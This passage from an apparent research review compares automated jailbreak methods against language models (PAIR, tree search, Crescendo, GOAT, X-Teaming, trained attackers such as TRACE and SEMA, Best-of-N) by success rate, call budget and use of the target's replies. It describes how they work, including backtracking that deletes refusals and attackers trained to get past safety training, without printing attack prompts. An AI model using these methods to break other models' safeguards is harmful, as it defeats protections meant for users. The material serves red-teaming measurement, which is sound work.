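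The same data allow a comparison of two strategies at three target calls. An attacker can try each template once without reading any replies, or pick one template and refine it up to twice. On Mistral-7B, trying each template once succeeded on 48% of requests, while refining a single template succeeded on 59% on average. On Qwen3-0.6B, the two strategies nearly tied, at 66% and 67%. Refining the best template succeeded on 69% of requests on Mistral-7B and 75% on Qwen3-0.6B, but an attacker would have needed earlier tests to know which template was best.

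On Mistral-7B, the later prompts seem to have been better than the first, which broke 20% of requests. Plain repetition, with three independent opening prompts that each had a 20% chance, would succeed at most 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, because differences in difficulty between requests can only lower that figure. Refinement reached 59%. The second prompt broke 25% of the remaining requests and the third broke 32% of those still left, whereas under repetition that share should stay level or fall.

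The result is less clear for Qwen3-0.6B, where the ceiling for repetition is 68% and refinement reached 67%. With 100 requests per setting, differences of several points could be due to chance on either model.

### A score that only ever reports failure

PAIR stops at the first success, so every score that reaches the attacker is a 0. As the previous section showed, an attacker can use this kind of feedback only to decide when to stop. If later prompts do improve, the attacker must be learning from the text of the replies or from its own record of what it has already tried.

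This applies to the version of PAIR with a yes-or-no judge. The attacker's instructions describe a rating from 1 to 10, where only a 10 counts as a jailbreak. When a judge such as GPT-4 supplies that rating, a failed prompt can score anything from 1 to 9, so the attacker can tell a near miss from a flat refusal. Some newer attacks give the attacker more detailed feedback. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), the judge rates how relevant, specific and complete each reply was.

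A score of 0 can also be wrong. Chao and colleagues checked Llama Guard against 100 replies that three experts had labeled. It flagged only 7% of the harmless replies, which is why they chose it, but it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. So PAIR must sometimes have scored a working prompt as a failure, and the attacker then revised it.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) note that the score in their own PAIR-style attack always indicates failure. They also tested how much the attacker gains from seeing the target's replies. With up to ten prompts per request, the attacker succeeded on 72 of 100 requests against Qwen2.5-7B. When they hid the replies and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed, it still succeeded on 70. With a defense in place, it succeeded on 48 with the replies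 and 41 without them. Chance could easily explain both differences.

This suggests another explanation for the improvement on Mistral-7B. An attacker that knows its last idea failed can try a different one without knowing why it failed. The attacker is still using its history, but it gains little from the target's words.

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR by letting the attacker explore several variations at once and throw out the weak ones. Their method adds an evaluator, GPT-4 in the main tests, which checks the prompts as well as judging the replies. Each round has four steps:

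1. **Branching.** For every prompt still in play, the attacker reads the history of attempts and replies that led to it and writes b variations.
2. **Pruning before the query.** The evaluator reads the new prompts and discards any that no longer ask for the original information. The target never sees these.
3. **Query and score.** Each remaining prompt goes to the target in a fresh context. The evaluator rates the replies from 1 to 10, and a 10 ends the search.
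4. **Pruning after scoring.** The w prompts with the highest ratings stay in play, and the rest go.

The branching factor b was 4, the width w was 10, and the search could run to a depth d of 10 rounds. The first round makes at most 4 target calls, the second at most 16, and each later round at most 40. Mehrotra and colleagues put the maximum at w × b × d = 400 calls, which is slightly too high because the first two rounds are smaller. A single PAIR stream is the special case of this search with b = 1 and no pruning.

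The second step matters most in the shop example. After a few refusals, the attacker might start asking the bot how discount codes work in general. The bot would answer, but the answer would be useless to the attacker. The evaluator can detect this from the prompt alone, so the attacker doesn't need to send it to the bot.

Tree search broke GPT-4-Turbo on 84% of 50 AdvBench requests, with an average of 22.5 calls per request. PAIR succeeded on 44%, with an average of 47.1 calls. On GPT-4o, the success rates were 94% for tree search and 78% for PAIR. The call averages include failed searches, so they aren't comparable with the "queries per success" that Chao and colleagues report.

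The two methods also had different call limits. On Llama-2, PAIR failed on every request and averaged exactly 60.0 calls, which implies a limit of 60, compared with up to 400 for tree search. This difference didn't matter much on GPT-4-Turbo, where tree search used fewer calls than PAIR. It probably did matter on Claude 3 Opus, where tree search reached a 60% success rate with an average of 116.2 calls, nearly twice PAIR's limit, while PAIR reached 24%. Newer comparisons such as *Fair ASR* (2026) give both methods the same number of target calls.

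The judge also inflated the gap. GPT-4 both guided the search and scored the final results, so tree search had more chances to find replies that GPT-4 would count as jailbreaks but a human would not. When the researchers judged the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, the success rates on GPT-4-Turbo were 76% for tree search and 58% for PAIR, reducing the lead from 40 points to 18. Most of the change came from PAIR's rate going up, which is odd because the researchers also estimate that GPT-4 missed no jailbreaks.

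### What branching and pruning contribute

Mehrotra and colleagues ran two reduced versions on GPT-4-Turbo, and a third version that replaced the 1-to-10 ratings with yes-or-no scores.

| Version | Success rate | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic filter | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| Yes-or-no scores | 86% | 23.4 |

The off-topic filter is the clearest example of a gain that doesn't depend on the target's replies. It checks only prompts, so an attacker could apply it before contacting the target. Without the filter, the search needs about 2.5 times as many queries, based on the paper's figures, although the text says "nearly twice". The filter also requires extra calls to the evaluator, which a count of target calls leaves out.

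The filter also seems to raise the success rate, from 72% to 84%, although the difference is only six requests. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that without it, off-topic prompts can fill all ten places at the end of a round and push out the useful ones. This can happen because the target model answers off-topic prompts willingly.

Branching has a much larger effect on success, but the version without it is a strange comparison. A single chain makes few calls, so the researchers ran it 40 times per request and counted a success if any run worked. The 40 runs averaged 33.1 calls in total. Since 52% of these 40-run searches failed, the failed ones can have averaged at most about 64 calls, or 1.6 per run, although each run was allowed up to ten rounds.

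The off-topic filter is probably the reason. With one prompt per round, the chain ends the first time that prompt is off-topic, whereas a tree with four prompts per round usually has another branch to continue from. The version without branching was therefore close to trying 40 opening prompts with very little refinement.

Read this way, the result is some of the better evidence for feedback in either paper. The full method, which went through several rounds of replies, beat a large number of near-openers with fewer calls. But the openers may have been almost identical, in which case forty of them would be little better than one. The paper lists a setting for the attacker (a top-p of 0.1, against 0.9 in Chao and colleagues' tests) that makes it pick the most likely words nearly every time. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that many of the first prompts in PAIR's parallel streams followed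 nearly the same strategy, which they attributed to every stream starting from the same history.

Branching avoids this because each branch soon has a different history. The replies may help here just by differing from each other, even if they contain nothing useful about the target.

### How much the tree search uses the replies

The yes-or-no version tests whether the replies help the search decide which prompts to keep. Normally the evaluator's ratings guide this choice. With yes-or-no scores, a "yes" ends the search, so every prompt that reaches the last pruning step has the same score, and the method chooses among them arbitrarily. Without the ranking, the success rate was 86% instead of 84%, a difference of one request. Choosing branches by how promising the replies looked apparently added nothing on this test. The attacker could still read the replies, so they may have helped it write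 prompts.

Keeping a record of failures can even make an attacker's later prompts worse. Mehrotra and colleagues found that after one off-topic prompt, the attacker's next prompt was more likely to be off-topic too, even with the failure in its history. Language models tend to continue the pattern in their context, and here the pattern is a series of off-topic prompts. The filter helps by removing them from the history.

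The search depends heavily on the judge that decides when to stop. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 as the evaluator, the success rate on GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, and the average search lasted only 4.4 calls. GPT-3.5 repeatedly misclassified harmless replies as jailbreaks, which ended the search. A simple check for refusal phrases did equally badly for the same reason. Repeated sampling would also stop too early with a poor judge, so the benefit of a good judge is not specific to refinement.

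## How in-conversation attacks work and what their own tests show

An attacker working within a conversation can build on what the target has already agreed to, which isn't possible in PAIR and tree search because the target starts afresh with every prompt. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known conversation attack. Crescendo exploits a model's tendency to continue in line with the text in its context, especially text the model wrote itself.

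### Crescendo step by step

The three Microsoft researchers first carried out the attack by hand and then automated it, with GPT-4 as both attacker and judge. Each run starts with an empty history on both sides and repeats these steps:

1. The attacker writes a question. It works from the goal, general instructions with examples, the target's latest reply, and a log of its earlier questions with summaries of the replies and the judge's scores.
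2. The target reads the question together with the earlier exchanges in its context, and replies.
3. A refusal judge checks whether the target refused or a content filter stepped in. If so, the program deletes the question from the target's context and leaves the refusal out too. The attacker keeps the refused question in its log and tries a different one in the next round.
4. If the target didn't refuse, its reply joins the context. A judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal and how fully, from 0 to 100%. A second judge checks the first one's reasoning, because GPT-4 sometimes recognized a success but declined to call it one. The attacker receives the verdict and the percentage.

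Step 3 is the backtracking described earlier. The percentage in step 4 tells the attacker more than PAIR's yes-or-no score does.

### How many target calls Crescendo can make

Each run lasts ten rounds, and the researchers made ten independent runs per request. The printed algorithm makes one target call per round, and a refused question uses up its round, so each request takes at most 10 × 10 = 100 target calls. The algorithm has no early stop, although the text says the attack ends when it succeeds. Stopping early would lower the average number of calls but not the maximum.

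A separate limit allows ten deletions per run, which would have no effect in a ten-round run if every refusal used up a round. The researchers also tried allowing 20 deletions in ten rounds, which would be pointless under that rule, so their software may have let the attacker retry refused questions without losing a round. In that case a run could make 20 calls, and the maximum would be 200 per request.

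### The 2024 comparison with PAIR

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with PAIR on 50 AdvBench requests. Both targets are now old.

| Target and measure | Crescendo | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, average success rate of a run | 56.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4, at least one success in ten runs | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini Pro, average success rate of a run | 82.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemini Pro, at least one success in ten runs | 100% | 80% |

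The paper's abstract gives Crescendo's lead over its rivals on GPT-4 as 29–61%. Those percentages are the gap in success rate divided by Crescendo's own success rate. In percentage points, the lead over PAIR was 16.2.

Crescendo and PAIR each had ten runs per request, with GPT-4 as the attacker and the same final judge, but the researchers did not give them equal numbers of calls to the target model. They ran PAIR on its default settings, so each run was probably a whole search. At the 90-call limit from the previous section, ten searches could make 900 calls, nine times Crescendo's published maximum of 100.

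The scoring, however, probably favored Crescendo. A Crescendo run counted as a success if any of its replies did. When a PAIR run produced several prompts with similar scores, the researchers picked one of the best at random, so a prompt that worked could be passed over. The judge that scored the final results had also guided Crescendo during the attack.

PAIR also reads replies, so Crescendo's higher scores are little evidence of how much reading them helps. A better comparison is the Contextual Interaction Attack, which plans its conversation in advance. It averaged 35.6% on GPT-4 and 42.4% on Gemini Pro, well below Crescendo. But it also used different instructions and could not delete refusals, so reading replies may explain only part of the gap.

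Crescendo doesn't always outperform PAIR. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), He, Wen and colleagues tested both on Llama 3.1 8B with 159 HarmBench requests and a default limit of five turns per conversation. PAIR succeeded on 35% of the requests and Crescendo on 23%.

### What Crescendo gains from replies and deletions

Russinovich and colleagues also took the questions from successful conversations with other models and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which made the attack planned rather than adaptive. The reused questions worked at least 90% of the time on a political misinformation task but almost never on two of the hardest tasks. Conversations tailored to the target did better overall.

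This suggests that adaptation matters mainly on hard requests. However, the test put planning at a disadvantage, because some of the borrowed questions referred to things that only the original model had written. A plan designed to work without replies would avoid that problem.

Many of Crescendo's successes came too early for adaptation to have played much of a part. Across 15 tasks and five models, it succeeded in 72 of the 75 combinations. In 13 of them, the shortest successful run took one question, so the attacker hadn't read any replies, and in another 28 it took two. These are the lowest counts from repeated runs, so a typical run would have taken longer.

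The test of deleting refusals from the conversation gives clearer evidence about target memory. The researchers allowed 0, 5 or 10 deletions per run against GPT-4. Without deletions, some tasks still succeeded every time, but others became much harder. Doubling the rounds to 20 made up for only part of the loss. If the software followed the printed algorithm, runs with and without deletions made the same number of target calls, so the difference came from leaving refusals in the context. Earlier turns can also help the attacker. In one short conversation with Llama 2, removing the first question made the last one far less likely to succeed.

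### GOAT: reasoning before each turn

*Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler loop built at Meta, with no deletions and no judge inside the conversation. The attacker is a model that Meta trained to be helpful without regard to safety. Its instructions describe seven known jailbreak techniques, which it can combine freely.

Before each message, the GOAT attacker writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about its progress and a strategy for the next turn. Only the message goes to the target. The attacker sees the whole conversation and its own earlier reasoning, and the target's context keeps every exchange, including refusals. GOAT uses the attacker's own assessment instead of Crescendo's numerical scores, which requires fewer calls to a judge but makes the attack depend on how well the attacker interprets the replies.

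Each GOAT conversation lasts five turns. A judge then checks all the replies, and the attack succeeds if any of them breaks the rules. On JailbreakBench's 100 requests, with ten conversations per request, GOAT succeeded on 97% against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. Pavlova and colleagues call this ASR@10 because they count conversations, but at five target calls per conversation it is ASR@50. GOAT also beat Crescendo on all five targets under the same five-turn limit, though that is half Crescendo's usual length.

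Attacks succeeded more often as conversations got longer. Pavlova and colleagues suggest that targets may be less safe later in a dialogue, or that the attacker benefits from extra chances to adjust. The study didn't include a comparison with five separate prompts, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the extra tries alone.

### X-Teaming: planning and revision

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacker's job among several models. A planner writes a varied set of plans before the target has said anything. For each plan, an attacker opens a new conversation and bases each message on the plan, the conversation so far and the scores of earlier replies. A verifier scores each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 means the attack fully succeeded.

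Replies can change the attack in two further ways. If the score falls from one turn to the next, an optimizer rewrites the latest message, up to four times. If a plan runs out before the turn limit and the attack hasn't succeeded, the planner reads the conversation and extends the plan.

The standard setting used ten plans and seven turns per conversation, which allows up to 70 target calls without rewrites. With rewrites, the maximum is 310 if the target answers every one. The first turn has no rewrites because the score can't fall there. On HarmBench, this setting succeeded on 94.3% of requests against GPT-4o, 87.4% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3.

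For two Claude models, the researchers used 50 plans, ten turns and five rewrites, which raises the maximum to between 500 and 2,750 calls. The success rates were 67.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main table lists these figures beside those from the smaller setting, with a note explaining the difference.

In a test on a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against conversation attacks, the success rate rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40. If each batch of ten plans independently failed on 29.3% of requests, all four batches would fail on only 0.7%. More varied attempts are therefore enough to explain the rise, and the attacker has all these plans before it reads a reply.

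A later rerun also suggests that much of X-Teaming's success comes from trying multiple conversations per request. *SEMA-Auto* reports that X-Teaming succeeded on 52.8% of requests against GPT-4o with one attempt each, compared with 94.3% in the original test, which allowed up to ten plans. The two tests used different judges and somewhat different requests, so the number of attempts may not explain the entire gap.

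### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

GOAT and X-Teaming get their attack strategies from instructions, while other attackers learn theirs through reinforcement learning. These attackers hold many practice conversations with a target, a judge scores the outcomes, and training makes the attackers more likely to repeat what worked.

TRACE, a method from He and colleagues, trains a small attacker, Qwen2.5-3B, in this way, giving more weight to turns that mattered to the outcome. In a successful conversation, it estimates each turn's contribution by removing that turn and checking whether the final reply becomes less harmful. In a failed one, it assigns more of the blame to messages that strayed from the topic or were unusually harmful or harmless for that stage.

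They tested the attacker on three open models and three sets of requests, with one conversation of up to five turns per request:

| Attacker | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 29.0% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.4% |
| After TRACE, trained on the tested model | 85.0% |
| After TRACE, trained on two models together | 87.1% |
| X-Teaming, with GPT-4o as the attacker | 38.4% |

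All of these attackers read the replies during the test, so access to feedback can't explain the improvement from 29.0% to 87.1%. Training may have taught the attacker to respond better to replies, or just to write better messages regardless of the reply.

Some of what the attacker learned was specific to the target it trained against. An attacker trained against gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 56.0% of HarmBench requests when tested on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 79.7% for one trained against Llama. Reading Llama's replies during the test didn't make up for not having trained against it.

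The next table compares the four attacks at their reported budgets. The requests and judges differ, so it is not a ranking.

| Attack | Turns per conversation | Conversations per request | Most target calls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 10 | 10 | 100 as printed | GPT-4 98%, Gemini Pro 100% |
| GOAT | 5 | 10 | 50 | GPT-4 Turbo 88%, Llama 3.1 8B 97% |
| X-Teaming | 7 | 10 | 70, or 310 with rewrites | GPT-4o 94.3%, DeepSeek V3 98.1% |
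| TRACE | 5 | 5 | 25 | GPT-4o 96.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.1% |

### Planning every turn or reading each reply

Training also works for an attacker that never sees the target's replies during the test. *SEMA* (2026) describes an attacker that writes the whole conversation in advance. Its training reward depends on the target's final reply, so it learns which plans tend to work.

SEMA plans its conversation in advance, but it learned from thousands of replies during training, and what it learned is stored in the model's weights instead of in a log. Comparing it with a trained attacker that reads replies shows what reading them during an attack adds when both attackers have been trained.

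*SEMA-Auto* (October 2026) makes such a comparison. Its attacker reads each reply, then decides whether to stop or send another message. No judge takes part in the conversation.

Before training, the base model (Qwen2.5-7B) was bad at deciding when to stop and when to continue. It stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and kept going after 56.9% of replies that met the request but carried a disclaimer. It also failed to build on promising replies. When a reply scored just below the success threshold, the next one scored lower 65.7% of the time and higher 23.1% of the time. Chance alone would produce some decline after a high score, but the attacker also often repeated nearly the same message.

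Ordinary reinforcement learning made the attacker worse at deciding when to stop, and it learned either to stop after one turn or never to stop. To solve this, the researchers first fine-tuned the attacker on planned conversations with the correct decision marked at every turn. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the messages while continuing to teach the stopping decision from labeled examples.

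Training used far more target calls than the attack itself. The main training run had about 34,000 conversations of up to seven turns each. The success rates below don't account for those calls, and neither do TRACE's. The number of calls is more reasonable when spread over many requests, but for an attacker interested in one request, the total is the better figure to compare with PAIR's 90 calls.

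### What reading replies added

*SEMA-Auto* compares the attacks using 159 HarmBench requests and five targets: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each attack had one attempt per request. SEMA sent seven messages, X-Teaming was limited to seven turns, and the others were limited to ten. The figures are averages over the five targets.

| Attack | Reads replies during the test | Average turns | Success on the final reply | Success on any reply |
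|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | Yes | 3.7 | 82.2% | 88.8% |
| TRACE | Yes | 4.6 | 67.9% | 72.1% |
| SEMA | No | 7.0 | 67.4% | 83.8% |
| X-Teaming | Yes | 3.5 | 52.2% | 60.1% |
| Crescendo | Yes | 6.3 | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| GOAT | Yes | 10.0 | 17.6% | 63.0% |

The turn counts leave out any exchanges that an attack deleted, so they can understate target calls.

SEMA-Auto leads SEMA by 14.8 points when only the final reply counts, and by 5.0 points when any reply counts. Much of its advantage therefore comes from stopping at the right time. SEMA often gets the forbidden answer, then continues with its plan until the target returns to a safe one. Among conversations with at least one success, 20.3% of SEMA's ended on a reply the judge didn't count as a success, compared with 7.8% of SEMA-Auto's.

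Counting any reply gives SEMA more chances, because it always uses seven turns. When both attacks are cut to their first three turns, SEMA-Auto leads by 86.2% to 75.3%. This cut disadvantages SEMA, whose attacks are planned for seven turns, so a fair comparison would probably show a gap of between 5 and 11 points.

Reading the target's replies helped more in unfamiliar situations. SEMA, which follows a fixed plan, and SEMA-Auto, which reads replies, were both trained on AdvBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B. With those requests and that target, SEMA did slightly better, scoring 79.0% to SEMA-Auto's 77.5% on the final reply. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither had trained against, SEMA-Auto led by 76.0% to 54.8%. The pattern was the same for Russinovich and colleagues' borrowed questions, where a fixed plan lost the most when the target was new and the request was hard.

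The attackers also differ in their base models, which are Llama 3.1 8B for SEMA and Qwen2.5-7B for SEMA-Auto. A version of SEMA-Auto built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B averaged 72.1% on HarmBench, which reduces the lead over SEMA from 14.8 points to 4.7. On AdvBench the two were level, at 74.7% and 74.5%. It's still impressive for a 3B model to match an 8B one, but without a planner and a reader built on the same model, it's hard to say exactly how much reading replies helps.

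Even SEMA-Auto's successes usually involved little back-and-forth. The median successful conversation took two turns, so in at least half of the successes the attacker had received at most one reply before sending the message that worked. PAIR's successes also came mostly early. Failed HarmBench conversations lasted 7.6 turns on average.

### Why the stopping rule changes the results

GOAT's measured success rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 5.0% of HarmBench requests when only the final reply counted, and on 66.7% when any reply counted. GOAT has no way to stop, so it often continues past a success. A real attacker would already have the answer by then, so the higher figure is the better measure of exposure.

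*SEMA-Auto* defends the stricter rule, which judges only the last turn, by arguing that counting every turn gives a long conversation many chances to succeed by luck. The rule removes those extra chances, but it also makes the result depend on whether the attacker stops at the right turn.

Attacks that continue until a judge accepts a reply have a different problem, because the judge may accept some replies by chance and those mistakes then count as successes. The researchers sent replies that had ended Crescendo and X-Teaming conversations back to the same GPT-4o judges, with the same instructions and settings. Crescendo's judge accepted 82.8% of them again, and X-Teaming's accepted 92.0%. When Crescendo's judge changed its verdict, 71.0% of the new scores were 0 out of 100, so the reversals weren't limited to borderline cases.

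### Results on newer targets

Attackers trained only against Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on stronger models, succeeding on at most 19.5% of requests against gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers then retrained three of these attackers separately against each target, and added GPT-6 Astra as a target. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, judged on the final reply, with one attempt per request. Crescendo had no training.

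| Target | SEMA-Auto | SEMA | TRACE | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.5% | 61.6% | 54.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.5% | 40.9% | 39.0% | 9.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 54.1% | 27.7% | 14.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% | 26.4% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

SEMA beat TRACE on all four targets without reading any replies during the test. A well-trained plan can evidently help an attack more than access to replies. TRACE scored 3.8% on GPT-6 Astra, which shows that practice against a target doesn't guarantee a working attack.

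With ten attempts per request, SEMA-Auto reached 99.4% on gpt-oss-120b, 91.8% on GPT-5.4, 95.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 74.2% on GPT-6 Astra. It led SEMA by 3.2 to 10.7 points on those targets, a smaller lead than with one attempt. An attacker can therefore get some of the benefit of reading replies by sending more plans instead.

These figures depend heavily on the judge. Under a stricter judge based on GPT-4o mini, SEMA-Auto and SEMA had nearly the same single-attempt success rate on GPT-6 Astra, at 18.9% and 17.6%. Even when judges agree that an attack succeeded, their agreement doesn't show how serious the success is. In published examples against GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, the target called its account "non-operational" one turn before the end, yet all three of the study's judges counted the final reply as a jailbreak.

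## Comparisons that fix the number of target calls

The simplest argument for conversation attacks rests on comparing a whole dialogue with a single prompt. *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) used Grok-3-mini to attack three small models in conversation. After each refusal, the attacker read the target's reply and wrote a follow-up message, until it succeeded or reached a preset number of turns. The highest success rate was 86%, on Llama 3.1 8B, and Reddy and colleagues report that conversations raised success rates by "up to 51%" over single prompts. If that means 51 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, a single prompt succeeded about 35% of the time.

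A gap like this has several possible causes. The conversation made more target calls, the target had earlier turns in its context, and the attacker could read the target's replies. This attacker also recorded the framings and settings that had worked on earlier requests and reused them on later ones. The extra calls alone could explain the whole gap. By the retry formula, if five separate prompts each succeed 35% of the time, at least one would succeed on up to 88% of requests.

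Other researchers have removed the difference in calls by giving every attack the same budget, or nearly the same.

### Eleven attacks with 100 calls each

*Fair ASR* gives each of eleven attacks the same limit of 100 target calls per request. Every call counts, including those that are refused or blocked and any practice calls an attack makes before it starts. An attack stops at its first success. The main test uses five targets and 200 HarmBench requests, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge.

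The targets have no memory of earlier calls, so the study compares repeated sampling with fresh-prompt search and leaves conversations out.

The repeated-sampling attack, Best-of-N, sends the same request many times with random changes to its characters. It has no attacker model and ignores the replies. The random changes are essential here because the targets ran with their randomness switched off.

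Three of the other attacks work through a short list of handwritten templates. The remaining seven use an attacker model, which is Qwen2.5-7B in the main test. They include PAIR, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies and uses the target's replies to choose among them.

Which attack looks strongest depends on the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, tree search led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. The gap at 100 calls is only nine requests out of 200, so chance could explain it. The same reversal appears, though, in the averages over all five targets on another test set, JailbreakBench:

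| Target calls allowed | Tree of Attacks | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 50 | 65.4% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

A researcher who stopped at 10 calls would conclude that tree search beats sampling, and one who stopped at 100 would conclude the opposite.

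PAIR's figures at large budgets probably understate what it can do. *Fair ASR* ran it as a single stream of up to 100 prompts, although Chao and colleagues had found that PAIR gets stuck at depths beyond 50 and recommended 30 short streams instead.

### Attacks that do their work before the first call

The most successful attack in the study was ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside a scenario. Its success rate averaged 98.7% on HarmBench, and it needed 3.9 target calls per request. On JailbreakBench, it succeeded on 40.4% of requests with its first call, before it had any reply to use.

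Counting only target calls favors attacks that prepare their prompts carefully before sending them to the target, as ReNeLLM does. Its attacker model rewrites the request, a filter checks that the new version still asks for something harmful, and the attacker tries again if it doesn't. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call but made an average of 17.5 calls to the attacker model, while PAIR needed a budget of 13 target calls and made an average of 7.1 attacker calls.

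CodeAttack, which uses handwritten templates to present requests as programming tasks, averaged 90.7% on HarmBench with at most eight target calls, no attacker model and no use of replies. PAIR averaged 60.8% and tree search 70.3%, each with up to 100 calls. The budget doesn't include the time people spent writing the templates, as *Fair ASR* acknowledges. A template that works well on one model also may not work on another. DeepInception's eight templates averaged 24.1%, and none worked on gpt-oss-120b.

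### Sampling wins on some targets and loses on others

The averages also hide large differences between targets. These are the HarmBench results at 100 calls:

| Target | Best-of-N | PAIR | Tree of Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 79.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.0% | 41.0% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.0% | 30.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 78.5% | 85.0% |

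PAIR beat sampling on GPT-4o by 24 percentage points, and lost to it on gpt-oss-20b by 51.

One possible reason is that some targets' refusals reveal more than others. *Fair ASR* suggests that AutoDAN-Turbo, which also did badly on the gpt-oss models, had little to guide its choice of strategy because those models refuse in such uniform wording. This fits the theory, since an attacker learns only that it failed when every failed reply looks the same.

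But the gpt-oss models may just be weak against strange formatting. CodeAttack doesn't use the target's replies, and it succeeded on 89.5% of requests against gpt-oss-20b and 83.5% against gpt-oss-120b. If these models fail because the text is unusual, Best-of-N has an advantage over PAIR, which writes ordinary prose, regardless of what the refusals look like. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a test that hides the replies from PAIR and changes nothing else.

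### What the early calls suggest about learning

PAIR's results on JailbreakBench contain what looks like strong evidence of learning. Its first prompt succeeded 0.8% of the time, and within five calls it had succeeded on 29.8% of requests. If all five prompts had been as weak as the first, the success rate could have reached only

1 − (1 − 0.008)⁵ = 3.9%

The later prompts must have been far better than the first. Maple and colleagues found much weaker evidence of the same improvement when they tested PAIR on Mistral-7B.

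The first prompt's success rate is suspiciously low, however. In Maple and colleagues' tests, PAIR's opening prompts succeeded 20% to 31% of the time, though against different targets. The version of PAIR in *Fair ASR* may open with something close to the undisguised request. If so, much of the improvement would come from disguising the request, which an attacker can do without reading a refusal.

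Tree search doesn't show the same pattern. Its first prompt succeeded 16.4% of the time, so five equally good prompts could have reached 59%, but tree search reached only 36.4%. Its later prompts may still have been better than the first, since real requests vary in difficulty. But these figures can be explained without assuming that tree search learned from the replies.

### Sampling does worse on newer models

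*Fair ASR* also tested three newer commercial models with a budget of 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge. Tree search succeeded on 50% of JailbreakBench requests against GPT-5, 12% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Best-of-N succeeded on 7%, 2% and 12%, respectively.

On the older targets, sampling gradually caught up with tree search, drawing level at 30 calls. Here it fell further behind, with the average gap growing from 11 points after five calls to 28 after 20. This test stopped before 30 calls, but sampling would have needed a sharp reversal to catch up by then.

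The gap may grow even if tree search doesn't learn as it goes. Rewritten requests may simply work better on these models than requests with scrambled characters, so that more attempts with the better kind of prompt produce more successes. Tree search's first prompt succeeded 3.7% of the time, and 20 independent prompts at that rate could reach 53%, well above the 35.0% it achieved. Isolating the value of feedback would require a baseline attacker that rewrites requests just as well without seeing any replies.

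### Fresh prompts against conversations at about five calls

He and colleagues compared TRACE, their trained attacker from the previous section, with existing attacks from both families. They allowed one attempt per request and about five target calls. The table gives success rates, averaged over three sets of requests, for the existing attacks that don't train a conversation attacker.

| Attack | Target's memory | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
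|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | None | 71.2% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | Conversation | 44.5% | 35.6% | 35.1% | 38.4% |
| ActorAttack | Conversation | 37.3% | 37.0% | 35.4% | 36.6% |
| Crescendo | Conversation | 55.8% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 28.7% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | None | 43.2% | 30.9% | 3.3% | 25.8% |
| MUSE-A | Conversation | 44.5% | 15.6% | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| PAIR | None | 29.8% | 26.4% | 4.2% | 20.1% |

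ActorAttack builds its conversation around people or things connected with the request. MUSE-A searches through possible conversations, and Jailbreak-R1 is a model trained to write varied single prompts.

Neither family does better overall. AutoDAN-Turbo has the highest average success rate, even though its target has no memory of earlier attempts, and PAIR has the lowest. On gpt-oss-20b, the hardest target, the three single-prompt attacks all succeeded on about 4% of requests, while X-Teaming and ActorAttack reached 35%. This is the table's best evidence for using conversations, but a conversation wasn't enough by itself, since Crescendo and MUSE-A also use one and did badly on that model.

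He and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attacker or planner in the conversation attacks, to maximize their performance, but used Qwen2.5-7B for PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. Some of the 31-point gap on gpt-oss-20b may therefore come from GPT-4o being a better attacker than Qwen2.5-7B.

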